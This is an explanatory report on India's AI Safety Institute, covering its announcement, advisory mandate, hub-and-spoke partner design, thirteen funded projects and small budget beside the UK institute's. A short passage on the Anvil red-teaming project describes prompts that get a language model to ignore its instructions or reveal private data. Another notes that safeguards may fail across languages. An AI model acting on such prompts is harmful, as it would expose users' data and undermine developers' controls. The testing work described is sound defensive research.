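# The IndiaAI Safety Institute: structure, partners, funding and role

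## What is the IndiaAI Safety Institute, and why was it announced?

The IndiaAI Safety Institute is a state-backed body meant to study the risks of AI systems and produce tools, standards and guidance for dealing with them. It is part of the IndiaAI Mission, the central government's AI programme, and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) is responsible for it. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, announced it on 30 January 2025. It is unclear whether the institute has been fully set up. The government division that runs the Mission described the institute as established in May 2025, but in October 2026 the Mission's chief operating officer still referred to its formal constitution as a future step.

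### The announcement of 30 January 2025

Vaishnaw announced the institute to reporters at Electronics Niketan in New Delhi as a small part of a broader briefing. The headline of the official release, Press Information Bureau's *With robust and high end Common computing facility in place* (2025), promises a "safe & secure indigenous AI model" at an affordable cost, and most of the text is about computing power. The release also repeatedly mentions DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheaply trained model was then widely in the news. When reporters asked about DeepSeek, Vaishnaw replied that Indian servers could host its open-source model after security checks.

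The government had arranged for 18,693 GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models, against an original target of 10,000. About 10,000 were available that day. The exact total is uncertain, since the release's breakdown by chip type adds up to 21,576. The ministry's separate statement, MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), gives "18,000+". Vaishnaw also called for proposals to build Indian foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular uses, and required developers to train them on Indian datasets. He hoped for a first Indian model within six months.

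On safety, he said that India was establishing an AI Safety Institute and would take a "techno-legal approach", a phrase the release does not define. Vaishnaw came closer to defining it in October 2026, when he said that law alone could not regulate AI and that industry had to take the primary responsibility for its risks, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). The phrase most likely means that technical tools, such as deepfake detectors and auditing software, should do part of what a legislature might otherwise try to do by statute.

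The eight research projects that the Press Information Bureau listed alongside the institute in January 2025 fit that reading. One, at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Jodhpur, is on "machine unlearning", which means making a trained model lose particular things it has learned. In another, Civic Data Labs is building a toolkit that lets citizens take part in auditing algorithms. The Mission had picked all eight by December 2024 at the latest, before the institute was announced. So the institute brought together work that the government was already funding and gave it a way to add more.

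### Where the idea of an AI safety institute came from

*The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024), a Carnegie India essay, traces these institutes to the United Kingdom's November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Until then, companies had briefed officials on the possible dangers of their most capable models, but officials had little means of checking what they were told. At the summit, the participating companies committed to independent testing. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute to build the government's own capacity for such tests, and the United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and the European Union soon set up their own institutes.

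AI safety institutes are usually publicly funded. They give governments technical expertise, help them set policy according to risk, and evaluate models; the UK institute had tested five models by the middle of 2024. Their structures and powers differ considerably. The United States put its institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards. Singapore gave the job to an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University. The European Union's AI Office has legal powers under the EU's AI Act, while the UK institute, as Mohanty and Bharadwaj note, has no regulatory powers. India therefore had several existing models to choose from, and the simpler ones required neither a law nor a new building.

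At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to form an international network of safety institutes, through which governments would share testing resources and findings and monitor AI incidents together. The ten were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. India was not among them. It had signed the Bletchley declaration and it joined the broader ministerial statement at Seoul, both of which endorse the idea of safety institutes, but it had no institute of its own.

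Mohanty and Bharadwaj, writing a month after the Seoul summit, saw this as a reason to create an Indian institute. They argued that it would keep India involved in international discussions, including at the upcoming summit in France, and could contribute expertise to the safety tools India was already developing. They also thought industry would probably support it, because good national testing could prevent burdensome regulation and help Indian products meet requirements abroad. They urged the government to bring the interested parties together to discuss the idea.

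Vaishnaw announced the institute shortly before the French summit of February 2025. Diplomacy probably carried some weight in the decision, but the official releases of 30 January do not mention the summit. They give domestic reasons instead. The government wanted to address the risks of AI and wanted people to trust the Indian AI industry.

### The international network and India's absence from it

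India has not joined the network, though membership may have been part of the institute's purpose. The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. There, NIST announced the results of the members' first joint testing exercise and more than $11 million for research on synthetic content. Later lists of members include Kenya but not Germany and Italy, which had signed at Seoul.

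In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and changed the name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became its coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. India, which had announced its institute ten months earlier, is not on the list.

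The list had not changed by February 2026, when the UK's institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), published *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. AISI wrote that the network would next meet at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, so India was to host a meeting of a network it did not belong to. The latest list, in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (July 2026), followed a further meeting in Seoul and has the same ten members, without India. Neither publication explains India's absence. India may not have applied, or the members may have wanted to see a functioning institute first.

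### The IndiaAI Mission

The institute has no existence apart from the IndiaAI Mission. India's cabinet approved the Mission on 7 March 2024, with an outlay of ₹10,371.92 crore (a crore is ten million). It has seven parts, which the government calls pillars:

- IndiaAI Compute provides shared GPUs to researchers, startups and public bodies.
- IndiaAI FutureSkills pays for fellowships and sets up data and AI labs in smaller cities.
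- IndiaAI Startup Financing supports AI companies from their earliest stage onwards.
- The IndiaAI Innovation Centre develops large models trained on Indian data.
- The IndiaAI Datasets Platform makes public-sector data easier to find and use.
- The IndiaAI Applications Development Initiative funds uses of AI in fields such as health, farming and disaster management.
- Safe & Trusted AI pays for responsible-AI projects, self-assessment checklists and governance frameworks, and houses the institute.

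The IndiaAI Independent Business Division runs the whole programme. It is a unit of Digital India Corporation, a not-for-profit company under MeitY. The ministry and the division overlap in practice, since in January 2025 Abhishek Singh was both an additional secretary in MeitY and the chief executive of IndiaAI. MeitY described the new institute as "incubated by IndiaAI Mission", which suggests that it might one day become independent, though the ministry set no date or condition for that.

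### A consultation, and a question in Parliament

Before the announcement, government officials met representatives of industry, academia, civil society and international bodies to discuss the institute's "framework, scope, and operational model". MeitY's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), a written answer to Parliament dated 20 December 2024, describes this consultation in one paragraph. It does not include the date of the session, the names of any participants or their advice.

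The written answer responded to question 2933 from Derek O'Brien, a member of the Rajya Sabha, India's upper house. He asked whether the government saw the institute as "an advisor and not a regulator", and whether it had settled a procedure for selecting the institute's members. He asked for details or reasons on both points.

Jitin Prasada, the minister of state for electronics and IT, gave one long answer to all four parts, but did not say whether the institute would be an adviser or a regulator, or how its members would be selected. He began with the prime minister's vision of "AI for All". He then cited a Stanford University ranking that places India among the top four countries in AI, and figures from GitHub, a platform where programmers share code, on India's share of its projects. He described each of the seven pillars, including details such as the number of applications for a cybercrime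 hackathon, and annexed a list of 27 planned data labs. He mentioned the institute only at the end, in the paragraph on the consultation, where he wrote that it was meant to be a "key pillar in advancing AI governance", a phrase that could describe either an adviser or a regulator.

The government may not yet have decided on the institute's membership and powers, as the announcement was still six weeks away. But O'Brien had asked for reasons if the answer was no, and MeitY gave none. The government later answered the membership question in part, when it invited organisations to apply as partners under the institute's hub-and-spoke design. It has never directly answered the question about powers.

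### What the institute is supposed to do

IndiaAI gave the fullest statement of the institute's purpose in a call for partnerships published on 9 May 2025. The institute is to drive research and development on Indian tools, benchmarks and measurement systems that reduce AI risks, and to write frameworks, guidelines, protocols and best practices for AI governance in India. It is also to run training and awareness programmes and strengthen the country's preparedness for "next-generation AI systems", a phrase the call does not explain.

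This list does not explicitly include testing other people's models. *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), an opinion article in Hindustan Times, defines AI safety institutes as organisations that test models for risk and develop the science of measuring them. The first part of the Indian mandate covers developing that science. The wording on preparedness at most implies testing, which was the reason for creating the UK institute. India's version leans towards producing tools and guidance for domestic use.

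Every official text emphasises the institute's domestic focus. In January 2025 MeitY said that its research would use Indian datasets and fit the country's "social, economic, cultural, and linguistic diversity". The call also includes the wider aim of finding approaches to safety that are "relevant to the developing world". There is a sound technical case for this. AISI reported that members of the international network agree that evaluations should cover different languages and cultures, because a model's safeguards may work differently depending on where and how people use it. For example, a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in Marathi, and an institute in London is not especially well placed to test for this.

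The need remains. In October 2026 Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, said that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). His complaint was about the whole country, not the institute in particular, but the first line of the institute's mandate includes benchmarks.

### Legal basis and powers

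No statute or government order creating the institute can be found. IndiaAI wrote in its call that the institute "has been established" as part of the Safe & Trusted AI pillar, but cited no legal instrument. The January 2025 releases are based only on the minister's announcement. The call gives the institute the broad duty of ensuring that AI in India is safe and protecting citizens from "any harm" from its use. For this it provides technical tools, guidelines, frameworks, commitments and standards, but no power to demand access to a model, order a company to change one or impose a fine. MeitY's India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025, which give the institute a place in the country's AI governance, are not binding.

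The answer to O'Brien's first question is therefore, by default, that the institute is an adviser. This is not very unusual, since the UK institute also began without regulatory powers and still tested models.

The missing founding document is a more awkward problem. Business Standard reported that Sudeep Shrivastava, the Mission's chief operating officer, told a conference on 7 October 2026 that the Mission intended to add to its safety projects after the institute was formally constituted. If the institute had not yet been constituted then, the wording of May 2025 can only have meant that the government had decided to have an institute and had begun recruiting for it.

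India does not yet have a general AI law for the institute to help enforce, though some binding rules exist. Since February 2026, online platforms have had three hours to remove AI-generated content once a court or a competent authority flags it. On 8 October 2026, Vaishnaw said the time had come for a general framework and promised a consultation paper within a month, with safety as its most important point. The paper did not appear in that time, and by 6 December MeitY was citing developments in advanced AI models in connection with the delay, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

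## How does the hub-and-spoke model work, and who are the partners?

Under the hub-and-spoke model, a central office (the hub) decides what safety work India needs and assigns it to universities, companies and other organisations (the spokes), which do it with their own people. In October 2024, before the government announced the institute, *India's AI Safety Institute* (Sahiba, 2024) recommended a hub that would drive the agenda and spokes that would include startups, large companies, universities, civil society groups and government bodies. MeitY adopted the model in its January 2025 announcement. IndiaAI supplied most of the detail in May 2025, when it invited organisations to become partners.

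### The call for partnerships

IndiaAI opened the call on 9 May 2025, gave organisations until 9 June to apply and later extended the deadline to 9 July. Almost any Indian organisation with technical expertise in AI and suitable infrastructure could apply, including public and private universities, research institutes, startups, companies, trusts and government agencies.

Companies also had to be at least 51% owned by Indian citizens or people of Indian origin, and could not be subsidiaries of a foreign corporation, according to fundsforNGOs, a website that lists grants. An Indian subsidiary of a foreign developer such as Google or OpenAI therefore could not become a partner in a body that might one day test its parent's models, but an Indian company that builds models could apply.

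To apply, universities needed relevant publications and a working laboratory with servers and project staff. Each organisation could submit only one proposal, of up to 20 pages. Several could apply jointly if they set out who would do what.

Applicants had to say which of seven areas they could help with:

- AI safety research
- legal and ethical frameworks
- data standards
- training and public awareness
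- tools for developing AI
- testing and evaluation
- AI metrology, the science of measuring what AI systems do

In *India Opens Call for Partners to Build Safe & Trusted AI Ecosystem*, Anil Kumar also mentions red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. These areas cover testing more explicitly than the institute's mandate does.

### How work passes from the hub to a cell

IndiaAI gave the hub the job of allocating work to the partners, and expected each partner's work to change as AI does. According to fundsforNGOs, the hub considers the partner's expertise, the areas it offered to work on, its detailed proposal for each area, the make-up of its team, and the institute's own work plan. Only the work plan reflects what the institute itself wants done, so without a good one the network would mostly do what its members already wanted to do. IndiaAI did not include a plan in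 the call.

Each partner must set up a dedicated team, called an IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell. IndiaAI described the cells as the institute's "decentralised capacity", so the partners would employ most of the people doing the institute's work. Anil Kumar reports that an expert with over ten years of AI experience must lead each cell, and that the cell must have at least three technical staff, one of them stationed at MeitY in New Delhi. The partner must also pay at least half of the project's cost.

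The posting to Delhi may matter because it would give the hub a respectable central team even if it hired nobody itself. Ten partners would bring at least thirty technical staff, ten of whom would work in the ministry.

This hypothetical example follows the allocation procedure in the call. Suppose MeitY wants to know whether software that detects faked speech works in Indian languages. The hub looks through its partners' applications and finds a university that offered testing and evaluation and has speech scientists in its cell. The hub gives the university the task and asks a second partner with a large collection of Marathi and Tamil recordings to supply data.

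The university's cell takes real recordings in Marathi, Tamil and the mix of Hindi and English that many Indians speak, and uses several voice-cloning programs to make fakes of the same speakers. It runs each detector on all the clips and counts the missed fakes and wrongly flagged real clips in each language. Perhaps one detector catches 95 of 100 fakes in English but only 70 in Marathi. The cell sends these figures to the hub, and its colleague in Delhi explains them to officials. The hub could then release the clips as a public benchmark, advise police forces not to rely on the detector for Marathi, or ask another cell to find out why it fails.

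The part of this example where results return to the hub is guesswork. IndiaAI's call explains how the hub assigns work, but it includes no procedure for checking a cell's results, resolving a disagreement between two cells or deciding what to publish.

### The thirteen funded projects

The Safe and Trusted AI pillar also funds research projects, but running one does not make an organisation a partner. A grantee proposes a project on a theme IndiaAI has chosen, and its obligations largely end with the project, while a partner maintains a cell and takes on whatever work the hub allocates. An organisation could be both, and the grantees would be obvious candidates for partnership, but IndiaAI chose the first eight grantees months before it invited anyone to become a partner.

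There are thirteen projects. MeitY listed eight in its answer to Parliament in December 2024, and the government announced five more on 7 October 2025, in the Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025). Sudeep Shrivastava, the Mission's chief operating officer, still put the total at thirteen exactly a year later, Business Standard reported.

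| Round | Grantees | Project |
|---|---|---|
| First | IIT Jodhpur | Machine unlearning in generative models |
| First | IIT Roorkee | Synthetic data and a framework for reducing bias |
| First | National Institute of Technology Raipur | Reducing bias in health-care systems |
| First | DIAT Pune; Mindgraph Technology | Explainable, privacy-preserving AI for security |
| First | IIT Delhi; IIIT Delhi; IIT Dharwad; Telecommunication Engineering Center | Machine learning that protects privacy |
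| First | IIIT Delhi; Telecommunication Engineering Center | Tools for assessing a model's fairness |
| First | Civic Data Labs | ParakhAI, a toolkit for participatory audits of algorithms |
| First | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham; Telecommunication Engineering Center | Track-LLM, for testing the governance of large language models |
| Second | IIT Jodhpur; IIT Madras | Saakshya, a deepfake detection and governance framework |
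| Second | IIT Mandi; Directorate of Forensic Services, Himachal Pradesh | AI Vishleshak, for detecting deepfakes and forged signatures |
| Second | IIT Kharagpur | Real-time detection of faked voices |
| Second | Digital Futures Lab; Karya | Measuring gender bias in language models for agriculture |
| Second | Globals ITES; IIIT Dharwad | Anvil, a penetration-testing tool for generative AI |

Universities and technical institutes take part in eleven of the thirteen. The exceptions are ParakhAI and the project on gender bias in agriculture.

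IndiaAI opened the second round on 10 December 2024 and received more than 400 proposals, from which a committee chose five. Three of the five are for detecting deepfakes. *Designing India’s AI Safety Institute* (2025), Vision IAS's summary of a newspaper article, lists watermarking, ethical frameworks and risk assessment among the round's other focus areas. None of the winning projects is in those areas.

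AI Vishleshak is a project to build a forgery detector with the features investigators need. Its developers want it to handle video, audio and handwritten signatures, and to explain its results. They also want it to resist "adversarial" changes, which are small alterations a forger makes to a file to fool the software, and to work on kinds of forgery absent from its training data, where detectors often fail. One of the two grantees is a state forensic service, so the project has a likely user from the start.

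Anvil is the closest of the thirteen to the UK institute's work. Penetration testing means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses before someone else does. For a language model, this could mean writing prompts that get it to ignore its instructions or reveal private data.

The agriculture project deals with gender bias. A model that advises farmers might, for instance, assume that the farmer is a man and give a woman worse advice about credit or land. Digital Futures Lab and Karya plan to produce free public resources for measuring such bias, including a benchmark.

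Neither official list reports results from the projects, and Shrivastava said only that the projects were in place. Results may exist but not be public. IndiaAI's *Call for Expression of Interest on Stress Testing Tool*, a separate invitation under the same pillar, requires grantees to send IndiaAI progress reports at least every six months but does not require them to publish their findings. If the earlier grants had similar terms, the Mission should have a good idea of how the projects are going.

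Some evidence suggests that they have not changed much yet. Mayank Vatsa complained about the lack of Indian benchmarks a year after the agriculture project won its grant, and his own institution, IIT Jodhpur, takes part in two of the thirteen projects. Part of the reason may be that IndiaAI prefers tools that people can deploy. Its stress-testing call rules out academic concept notes and benchmarks that nobody could reuse.

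### Who the partners are

The extended application deadline passed in July 2025. Well over a year later, IndiaAI does not appear to have published a list of selected partners or the number of applicants, and it is unclear whether it has selected any partners.

The Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras has the most visible connection with the institute. CeRAI's website includes a page titled *AISI (AI Safety Institute)* among its advisory activities, which suggests that the centre has advised on the institute, but not that it runs a cell for it. DT Next's *IIT-Madras CeRAI’s role invaluable in India AI Impact Summit* says CeRAI was also one of the summit's "knowledge partners", but this does not show that the centre had joined the institute's network.

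Balaraman Ravindran, who heads CeRAI, chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI. In December 2025 the group met at IIT Madras to discuss a shared collection of safety datasets, benchmarks and tools for developing countries, which is very close to the institute's mandate. The programme, CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025), lists a panellist from the UK's AI Security Institute and several Indian officials, but nobody from the IndiaAI Safety Institute. If the institute had staff or partners by then, the meeting would have been a natural place for them to represent it.

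### A network or a central team?

Sahiba, who works at The Dialogue, a New Delhi think-tank, describes the UK's institute as a kind of startup within government, with a flexible approach to hiring. India chose to rely on people who already work elsewhere. This is cheaper and potentially quicker, because the universities already have laboratories, students and research under way. The government also avoids competing with AI companies for a large permanent staff. But Sahiba argued that India's institute should be more than a network, with ample funding and leading researchers who continuously track new harms. Professors with other duties may find it hard to keep up that tracking.

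India's diversity is the best argument for having many spokes. Omir Kumar, in *Responsible Computing*, cites Ravindran's point that researchers in the United States might concentrate on racial bias, while Indians also have to think about caste, religion and language. People who know how a surname can reveal caste in one state, or how teenagers mix two languages in another, are spread across the country. Mondaq's *India’s AI Safety Institute* reports that several participants in a consultation favoured spokes for this reason, expecting better regional representation and more local responses to problems. Industry experts made a related argument in October 2026, calling for a safety framework suited to India's languages and scale in Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026).

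This argument shows that India needs testers and data from many places, but a strong central team could also commission these, so it does not follow that the centre should be small.

Another reason to favour a network is the fear of bureaucracy. A 2024 Carnegie Endowment essay describes sceptics in industry who saw safety institutes as rule-making bodies and expected an Indian one to become another office that companies had to deal with. A network that companies can join looks less like a regulator. The fear was somewhat misplaced, since the UK's central team has no regulatory powers, and participants in the consultation that Mondaq describes agreed that India's institute should not have them either.

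Officials and technical experts do not talk to each other enough, and the staff posted to MeitY could also help with that. In an example Omir Kumar takes from Ravindran's talk, the government issued an advisory requiring watermarks on AI-generated content, then withdrew it within days after many experts said this would not work well. A specialist working at the ministry might have raised the objection before the advisory went out.

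The distributed design looks weakest for confidential testing. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* notes that safety institutes try to examine models before release. This requires a developer to share an unreleased product and perhaps its known weaknesses. The UK can offer developers one team and one set of security arrangements. In a network, every additional cell adds people and computers that could leak information, and some cells might belong to the developer's competitors. The hub could run sensitive tests itself with the staff posted to Delhi, but it would then need secure facilities and a permanent core of experts, and would start to resemble the UK's institute.

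Working with foreign organisations could also be difficult. Under the stress-testing call, grantees need IndiaAI's approval before they collaborate with any foreign party. IndiaAI also told prospective partners to follow its terms for grants, so a similar rule may well apply to them. A cell would then need permission to run a joint test with the UK's institute or to work with an American developer on its new model. Such a rule is understandable for security reasons, but it would delay these collaborations, which most need to move quickly.

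Coordination is also a problem, because the hub cannot compare results if one cell counts a model's evasive answer as a refusal and another counts it as a failure. Ravindran has noted that experts already use different terms for AI safety, which makes agreement hard. Common software would help. The UK's institute has released Inspect, an open-source platform for evaluating models, and Indian cells could use it to run their own tests in Indian languages. The hub could require cells to use Inspect from the first day, and India would not need to join the international network to do so.

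Many of these problems are reasons to combine the two designs. In the United States, NIST ran its institute centrally but gathered over 280 organisations into a consortium to help develop guidelines and standards. Several participants in the Indian consultation also proposed combining central coordination with hub and spoke. For India, this would probably mean a core team that tests the most capable models and sets common methods, and cells that contribute language expertise, local knowledge and specialised research. The published design allows for such a team but does not guarantee one.

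It is also unclear how independent the partners would be. They would depend for their assignments and part of their budgets on a ministry that also promotes Indian AI. Under the stress-testing terms, MeitY's secretary or IndiaAI's chief executive makes the final decision in any dispute, and IndiaAI can take over a project's intellectual property without compensation "in the interest of Indian sovereignty". A university under such terms might hesitate to publish an embarrassing result about a government-backed model. A company that sells AI could help write the tests for its own products, and the call does not mention conflicts of interest.

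A team inside MeitY, however, would be no more independent of the government, and its members would have less protection than professors with permanent posts. Academics at institutions funded by the Mission can criticise publicly, as Vatsa did about benchmarks, but a civil servant in the hub probably could not.

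## How much money does the institute have?

The government has not published a budget for the IndiaAI Safety Institute. The closest public figure is the five-year budget of ₹20.46 crore (about $2.3 million) for the Safe and Trusted AI pillar, which houses the institute. The institute shares that money with the pillar's research projects.

### The pillar's share of the Mission

The allocations below come from *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues*, a report that the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology presented to Parliament on 30 March 2026.

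| Part of the Mission | Five-year allocation (₹ crore) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup Financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Applications Development | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets Platform | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe & Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |
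| Total | 10,371.92 | |

The Safe and Trusted AI pillar has a budget that averages about ₹4.1 crore a year. The datasets pillar, the next smallest, gets nearly ten times as much, and overheads and contingency get five times as much.

Some single items cost far more than the whole pillar. The government awarded ₹988 crore, 48 times the pillar's five-year allocation for safety work, to BharatGen, a consortium led by IIT Bombay that is building open-source models for Indian languages, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India’s Big AI Build*. The six-day AI Impact Summit of February 2026 had cost the government ₹65 crore by 9 March, over three times the pillar's allocation, according to The Tribune's *Rs 65 crore spent on India AI Impact Summit*.

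Safety research can cost much less than training large models, which takes thousands of GPUs for months. But the Mission could easily have afforded to spend more on safety. Raising the pillar's budget to ₹100 crore would have taken less than 1% of the Mission's total outlay.

### Why the institute has no figure of its own

The institute and the projects are designed to draw on the same money. The National e-Governance Division (NeGD, 2025) described partners as joining the hub and "taking up projects under the Safe and Trusted Pillar". MeitY likewise lists establishing the institute and developing safety tools and checklists as a single target for the Mission. IndiaAI did not name a sum for the institute or any partner in its call for partnerships.

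The pillar's allocation is also older than the institute. On 20 December 2024, MeitY gave the Rajya Sabha (2024) the same breakdown, with the same ₹20.46 crore for safety. Vaishnaw announced the institute six weeks later, and the figure had not changed by March 2026. The published figures show no new money for the institute, which had to share the pillar's allocation with eight projects already being funded.

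MeitY gives some very small bodies their own budget lines. The Data Protection Board, which is to enforce India's privacy law, had a line of ₹2 crore in 2024–25 and spent none of it. Its allocation for 2026–27 is ₹10 crore, according to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026). That is more than twice what the whole Safe and Trusted AI pillar gets in an average year. The institute has no line of its own, probably because, unlike the board, it has no basis in statute.

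The official lists don't give budgets for the thirteen funded projects, so the amount left for the institute can only be estimated roughly. In its stress-testing call, IndiaAI capped its funding at ₹1 crore per project for one year. If the thirteen projects each received that amount, they would take ₹13 crore, leaving about ₹7.5 crore for the institute over the full five years, before any stress-testing grants. The projects may have cost more or less than this.

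### Allocation and cash

An allocation of ₹20.46 crore does not mean that the pillar has received ₹20.46 crore. The cabinet set a ceiling for five years, but the finance ministry decides each year how much of it MeitY can use. It sets a budget estimate before the financial year begins in April and a revised estimate partway through. The Standing Committee gives these figures for the Mission as a whole, in crores of rupees:

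| Financial year | MeitY asked for | Budget estimate | Revised estimate | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 551.75 | 551.75 | 173.00 | 19.24 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000.00 | 2,000.00 | 800.00 | 256.86 (to 31 December 2025) |
| 2026–27 | 2,000.00 | 1,000.00 | – | – |

In its first full financial year, the Mission spent 11% of a budget that the finance ministry had already cut by more than two-thirds. By the end of 2025, more than a third of the way through its five years, it had spent ₹276 crore in all, less than 3% of the outlay.

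IndiaAI had received ₹400.94 crore, or 3.9% of the outlay, by 9 February 2026, according to the website veda.ng, which cites MeitY's reply to Rajya Sabha question 1668. This is higher than the slightly earlier figure, but the two may not measure quite the same thing, because a ministry can release money before the Mission spends it. If they do measure the same thing, the total rose by about ₹125 crore in under six weeks, which would fit MeitY's statement that work had sped up.

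The Mission is unlikely to use its full outlay on time. Even if it spent all of its revised budget for 2025–26 and all of its budget for 2026–27, it would reach only about ₹1,819 crore by March 2027, leaving two years to spend more than ₹8,500 crore. The ₹20.46 crore for safety is also best read as an upper limit.

The same caution applies to the large awards. BharatGen's ₹988 crore is more than twice the total cash IndiaAI had received by February 2026, so the consortium cannot have had the full amount by then. *India AI Mission*, an analysis by the Indian think-tank Takshashila Institution, puts the computing subsidies "disbursed" at over ₹1,100 crore, but this too must be largely money promised and not yet paid.

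It is unknown how much of the cash went to safety because MeitY's reply gave allocations by pillar but cash only for the whole Mission, as veda.ng points out. If the safety pillar had received 3.9% of its allocation, like the Mission overall, it would have had about ₹0.8 crore, less than the cap for a single stress-testing project. It may well have received a larger share, because it started early and did not have to buy computing power first.

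### What the parliamentary committee found

The committee was unhappy about both the cuts and the slow spending. It noted that the Mission had used only 32% of its revised 2025–26 budget by the end of December, and that its new budget was half of what MeitY had requested. It asked the ministry to explain the low spending. It also said MeitY's failure to persuade the finance ministry to provide enough money was "a matter of concern". That criticism applied to MeitY's whole budget, not only the Mission's.

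MeitY replied that the Mission had spent its early period setting up institutions, consulting interested parties and writing guidelines, and that activity had picked up in recent months. This is a reasonable excuse for the first year but a less convincing one for the second, when MeitY had asked for ₹2,000 crore and presumably had plans for spending it.

The committee urged MeitY to seek more funds, but MeitY said the finance ministry made the cuts because spending in the first half of the year had been low. More persuasive requests would not fix low spending. ThePrint's *MeitY failed to convince finance ministry for funds for key tech initiatives* (2026) reports that the committee also called for more realistic budgets and closer coordination between ministries, which seems to address the problem more directly.

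The committee's observations on the Mission hardly mentioned safety. They covered GPUs, Indian foundation models, datasets, and the power and water that data centres use. MeitY had listed the safety institute among the Mission's targets, but the committee did not comment on it or on the size of the safety pillar, which is 0.2% of the outlay and easy to overlook in a budget review.

### What partners have to pay

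Partners must pay at least half of a project's cost, and Anil Kumar reports that they cannot use IndiaAI's money to buy hardware. He also mentions limits on overheads and travel but does not give the percentages. Under the stress-testing call, IndiaAI limits overheads to 5% of a project's budget and travel to 10%, and the limits for partners may be similar.

On a project costing ₹1 crore, a partner would therefore pay at least ₹50 lakh (₹5 million). If the 5% limit applied, the budget could include at most ₹5 lakh for administration, electricity and office space. Any servers the work needed would have to be available already, or the partner would have to pay for them itself.

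These terms suit organisations that already pay salaries and own laboratories. An IIT or a large central university has permanent professors, students and equipment. If IndiaAI counts existing staff time as a contribution, such a university might cover its half without raising any new money. Government agencies are in a similar position. A large Indian technology company could pay in cash and might consider influence over future standards worth the money.

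Small organisations would find it much harder. Startups have to justify every salary to their investors, and civil-society groups usually depend on grants tied to particular work. Many smaller colleges would be ineligible because they lack the required laboratory and publications. Joint applications help somewhat, since a small group that understands caste bias, for example, could apply with a university that has the servers. The rule against foreign subsidiaries also excludes some of the companies best able to pay.

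Partnership looks more expensive than an ordinary grant, since the stress-testing call does not require grantees to match the funding or maintain a cell. An organisation with one good idea would do better to apply for the grant, so IndiaAI may have had trouble attracting partners.

The sums would also be small. If the ₹7.5 crore left over in the estimate above went to ten partners and each partner matched its share, each cell would have about ₹1.5 crore. Spread over three years, this would pay four people an average of ₹12.5 lakh (₹1.25 million) a year, with nothing left for travel or data. A university could hire junior researchers at that rate, but would probably not attract many experts senior enough to lead a cell.

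### Comparison with the UK

AISI, the UK's institute, has a published budget of its own. DSIT (2025), the UK's science and technology department, allotted it £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, enough to maintain its current operations. DSIT warns that these figures are a guide and that actual spending may differ.

At recent exchange rates, AISI's £60 million a year is about 170 times the average annual allocation for India's Safe and Trusted AI pillar over its five-year funding period.

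The gap has since grown. In October 2026 the UK government promised AISI an additional £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The promise followed security incidents involving AI companies' models during testing, and is part of the package in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Even spread over four years, the money would raise AISI's annual budget by half.

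A direct comparison is somewhat unfair to India because researchers' salaries are much lower there, and Britain's AISI has to pay a large central staff for testing that the Indian mandate does not require. But the Indian figure also has to cover at least thirteen research projects, while the British figure is for one institute. Lower salaries might explain a fivefold or tenfold gap, but not the 170-fold gap between the two figures.

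### Is the institute underfunded?

The best defence of the small budget is that the institute can use resources others pay for. Partners cover at least half of their own costs, and the government subsidises computing power under a different pillar, whose budget is more than 200 times as large.

Even with the partners' contributions, the total would be about ₹41 crore over five years, or ₹8 crore a year, if the pillar's whole budget went to partners on the minimum terms. This is an upper estimate unless partners choose to contribute more than half, because the projects have already taken some of the money.

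The argument about computing is stronger, at least for testing. IndiaAI pays part of the price when approved researchers, startups and government bodies rent GPUs from private cloud companies. veda.ng gives a price of ₹153 an hour for an Nvidia H100, a chip suited to large models, and cites press reports that IndiaAI covers about 40% of users' costs. Running eight of these chips continuously for a month would cost about ₹880,000 before the subsidy and ₹530,000 after it. Many useful tests need less computing than that. There also seems to be spare capacity, since users were reportedly running only 22% of the GPUs that providers had committed.

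However, IndiaAI states in the stress-testing call that it will not provide computing resources to applicants. Grantees may still be able to apply separately for subsidised GPUs, as other researchers do, but they cannot count on getting them when they plan a project. The Takshashila Institution found that over 85% of the subsidy so far had gone towards developing Indian generative models. IndiaAI could easily reserve some of the idle GPUs for safety testing, with little loss to anyone.

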